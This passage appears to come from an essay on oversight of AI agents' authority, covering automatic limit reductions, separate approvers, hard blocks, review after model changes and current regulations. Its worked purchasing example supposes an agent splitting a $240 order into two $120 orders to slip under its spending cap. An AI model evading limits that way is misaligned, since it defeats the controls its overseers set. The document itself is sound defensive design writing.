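Archegos stayed over its limit for most of a year because Credit Suisse's staff could always put off acting. When an AI agent exceeds its limit, its overseer might have two working days to resolve the matter. If the matter is still unresolved after that, the limit would automatically fall to its previous level, so waiting would reduce the exposure.

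Engineers have already designed automatic reductions in agents' authority. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, describes cutting an agent's authority over one type of incident, but not others, if it fails too often within a set period. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), an agent's autonomy can fall without anyone's authorization but can't rise without it. This difference makes sense because a mistaken reduction usually only wastes some time.

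Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish, so the reduction should block new tasks but let the agent reach a safe stopping point. Some breaches will turn out to be false alarms, as they did for several of Credit Suisse's other clients. An overseer can also avoid the reduction by raising the limit just before the deadline, much as Lehman raised its limit instead of cutting its positions. The cumulative test would at least count that increase, and someone other than the overseer would have to approve it.

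### Separate whoever gains from whoever approves

MF Global's chief executive made trades himself and chose the risk officer who advised the board on them. A programmer who saves an allow-rule has even less supervision. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that rely on agents, only a person can raise an agent's level of trust, but a fixed program can lower it after a serious failure. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess potential customers alone but not negotiate contracts.

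That design stops an agent from expanding its own authority, but the person who approves an increase may want the work done faster. A company should give the decision to someone who does not benefit from the increase. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) adds that the company should document each increase and make spot checks afterward.

The evidence needs to be independent too. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and error rates often come from the same session that would gain authority from them. They suggest relying on an outside evaluator or a new human signature.

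Many users have no colleague to ask. For them, the best substitute may be to delay a broad allow-rule until the next day. In companies, the second person may know less about the work and start approving everything. *Making Agents More Consistent* acknowledges that asking people to authorize changes, instead of asking them to catch errors, may fail. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast answers can be signs of rubber-stamping.

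### Use hard blocks for irreversible actions

At Citigroup, hard blocks cancelled more than half of a mistaken order by value, and warnings stopped none of it. An agent needs hard blocks most for actions that nobody can undo, such as making payments, permanently deleting data and writing to people outside the company. The software that runs the agent's tools should enforce these blocks, not an instruction in the agent's prompt.

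Two companies in IMDA's framework show how this can work. Dayos, which automates office work, rated its IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

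Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority, which covers only that month's run and then expires automatically.

It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. If a company resets a password for an impostor, it can easily reset it again, but it can't undo what the impostor did with the account in the meantime. When a block stops legitimate work, someone other than the person requesting the action should be able to allow it that one time without changing the rule.

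### Review trust again when the model changes

An agent's track record may not apply after its model is replaced. Zhang and Zhang would have the user list in advance the changes that leave a grant of authority in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent is still within its limits. The list should also cover changes of task. An agent that moves from testing software to releasing it may run on the same model, but its mistakes now reach customers.

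*Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, includes replaying old tasks and automatically cutting an agent's autonomy if a model upgrade makes the results worse. A company that fully reviewed every new model might delay upgrades and keep using a less reliable one. It could instead keep the review short by replaying a standard set of tasks after each upgrade, and have a person approve irreversible actions until the new model has its own record.

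### A purchasing agent's cap, step by step

Suppose a small office lets an agent spend up to $100 per purchase, including tax and delivery, and counts related orders as one purchase. The manager uses the agent and can ask for a higher cap. The bookkeeper approves increases up to $150. Anything higher needs a full review by the owner, who has set a permanent ceiling of $400.

To gather evidence, the agent proposes purchases above its cap and the bookkeeper checks each one. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a similar system. It calculates a correction rate for each batch of outputs,

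correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / outputs in the batch,

and requires a person's explicit authorization before the agent gets more autonomy. The batches do not overlap, so the same good results cannot count twice.

The office also has to decide how large a batch it needs. By the earlier clean-record calculation, the expected loss per purchase is at most about 3L/n after n purchases without an error, where L is the price. Suppose the office accepts up to $7.50. It then needs

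n = 3L / 7.50 = 0.4 × L,

or 60 purchases for a cap of $150 and 80 for a cap of $200. Only purchases between the old cap and the new one count. At 20 such purchases a month, the first year might go like this:

| Date | Event | Cap | Rise since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The office sets the original cap | $100 | |
| April | The bookkeeper approves an increase after 60 purchases without a correction | $150 | 50% |
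| August | The owner approves an increase after another 80 and a full review | $200 | 100% |
| 1 September | The owner allows a higher cap for two weeks, for an office move | $300 | 200% |
| 15 September | The temporary increase lapses | $200 | 100% |
| 6 October | The agent splits a $240 purchase into two orders of $120 | $200 | 100% |
| 8 October | The deadline passes and the cap falls to its previous level | $150 | 50% |

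The agent had no record of purchases at $300, so the owner instead limited the possible loss with a total budget of $1,500 for the move.

In October the card let both orders through because each was under $200. A daily check that adds up orders from the same seller found the breach while the bookkeeper was away, and nobody had to decide to lower the cap.

When the bookkeeper returns, she finds that the agent got a new model on 1 October. She replays 80 old requests in a test environment, and the new model splits five of them, apparently to get free delivery. The office then sets the card to block any order that takes the week's spending with one seller over the cap. This measure is stricter than the old one, so the cap can stay at $150. To get back to $200, the new model needs 80 clean purchases of its own.

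That would take four months, and the manager could reasonably complain. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but here one habit caused all five. And a clean record means little if the bookkeeper approves whatever the agent proposes, so the owner might occasionally include a bad purchase to see if she rejects it.

The calculation also suggests where to stop raising the cap. A cap of $400 would require 160 purchases. If the office buys two items a month at that price, it would need more than six years to collect the evidence, while approving the purchases by hand takes a few minutes a month. For rare and expensive purchases, the office should keep a person in charge of approval.

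### What existing rules contain

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These would not normally include an agent that buys office supplies. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that year had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 14 does not yet bind companies.

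Singapore's framework already applies to agents of all kinds, but it is voluntary. Organizations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The first version dates from January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA expanded the framework in May.

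| Rule | Singapore's framework | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original mandate | Reviews of individual changes, but no cumulative test | None |
| Automatic lapse | Permissions limited to a period or session by default | None |
| Changed measure | Reviews when tools change | None |
| Deadline and default reduction | Refusal by default if the approval system fails, but no deadline for a breach | A way to stop the system safely, but no deadline |
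| Separate approver | Different duties for different teams, but no ban on approving one's own request | Two people, only for biometric identification |
| Hard blocks | Preferred to written instructions, with human approval for irreversible actions | Ability to override or stop the system |
| Review after a model change | Possibly a full review | None |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides this responsibility between a system's provider and the organization that uses it. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the organization's staff make the decisions. Awareness is a weak remedy if people have to judge hundreds of requests.

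In the United States, NIST, the national standards institute, is still deciding what its guidance should cover. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and whether its authority can change when it gets new tools. Their draft proposes a project that would produce a non-binding practice guide, and it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST scheduled a talk on the next steps for 10 November.

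Financial regulators come closest to a cumulative test. ESMA warns about minor recalibrations that add up, although it sets no threshold like 50%. The American and European rules that require hard blocks on trading orders are binding, and presumably also cover an AI agent that places such orders.

Signed payment mandates can enforce a hard block and an expiry date, but only where merchants and payment providers adopt them. *Provable Authority* (2026) compares several payment protocols and proposes one that also checks an organization's own record of who may approve what. The proposed protocol sets aside part of the total budget before each purchase, so two agents cannot both spend the last $100. A signature proves that the user agreed to a limit, but it does not show how often the user has raised that limit or whether the increase was wise.

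*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly describes how a website could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what the agent may do. Agents can also pass work to other agents, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving each receiving agent only the part of the authority that its subtask requires.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does, while an observer can only watch. The paper suggests certificates that state an agent's level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

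An autonomy level describes how independently an agent acts, not how much damage it can do. Two agents may both leave the user as approver even if one can spend $100 without asking and the other can spend $10,000. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats autonomy and permission as separate settings. A certificate would need to show the original and current values of both for anyone to see how far the mandate had grown.
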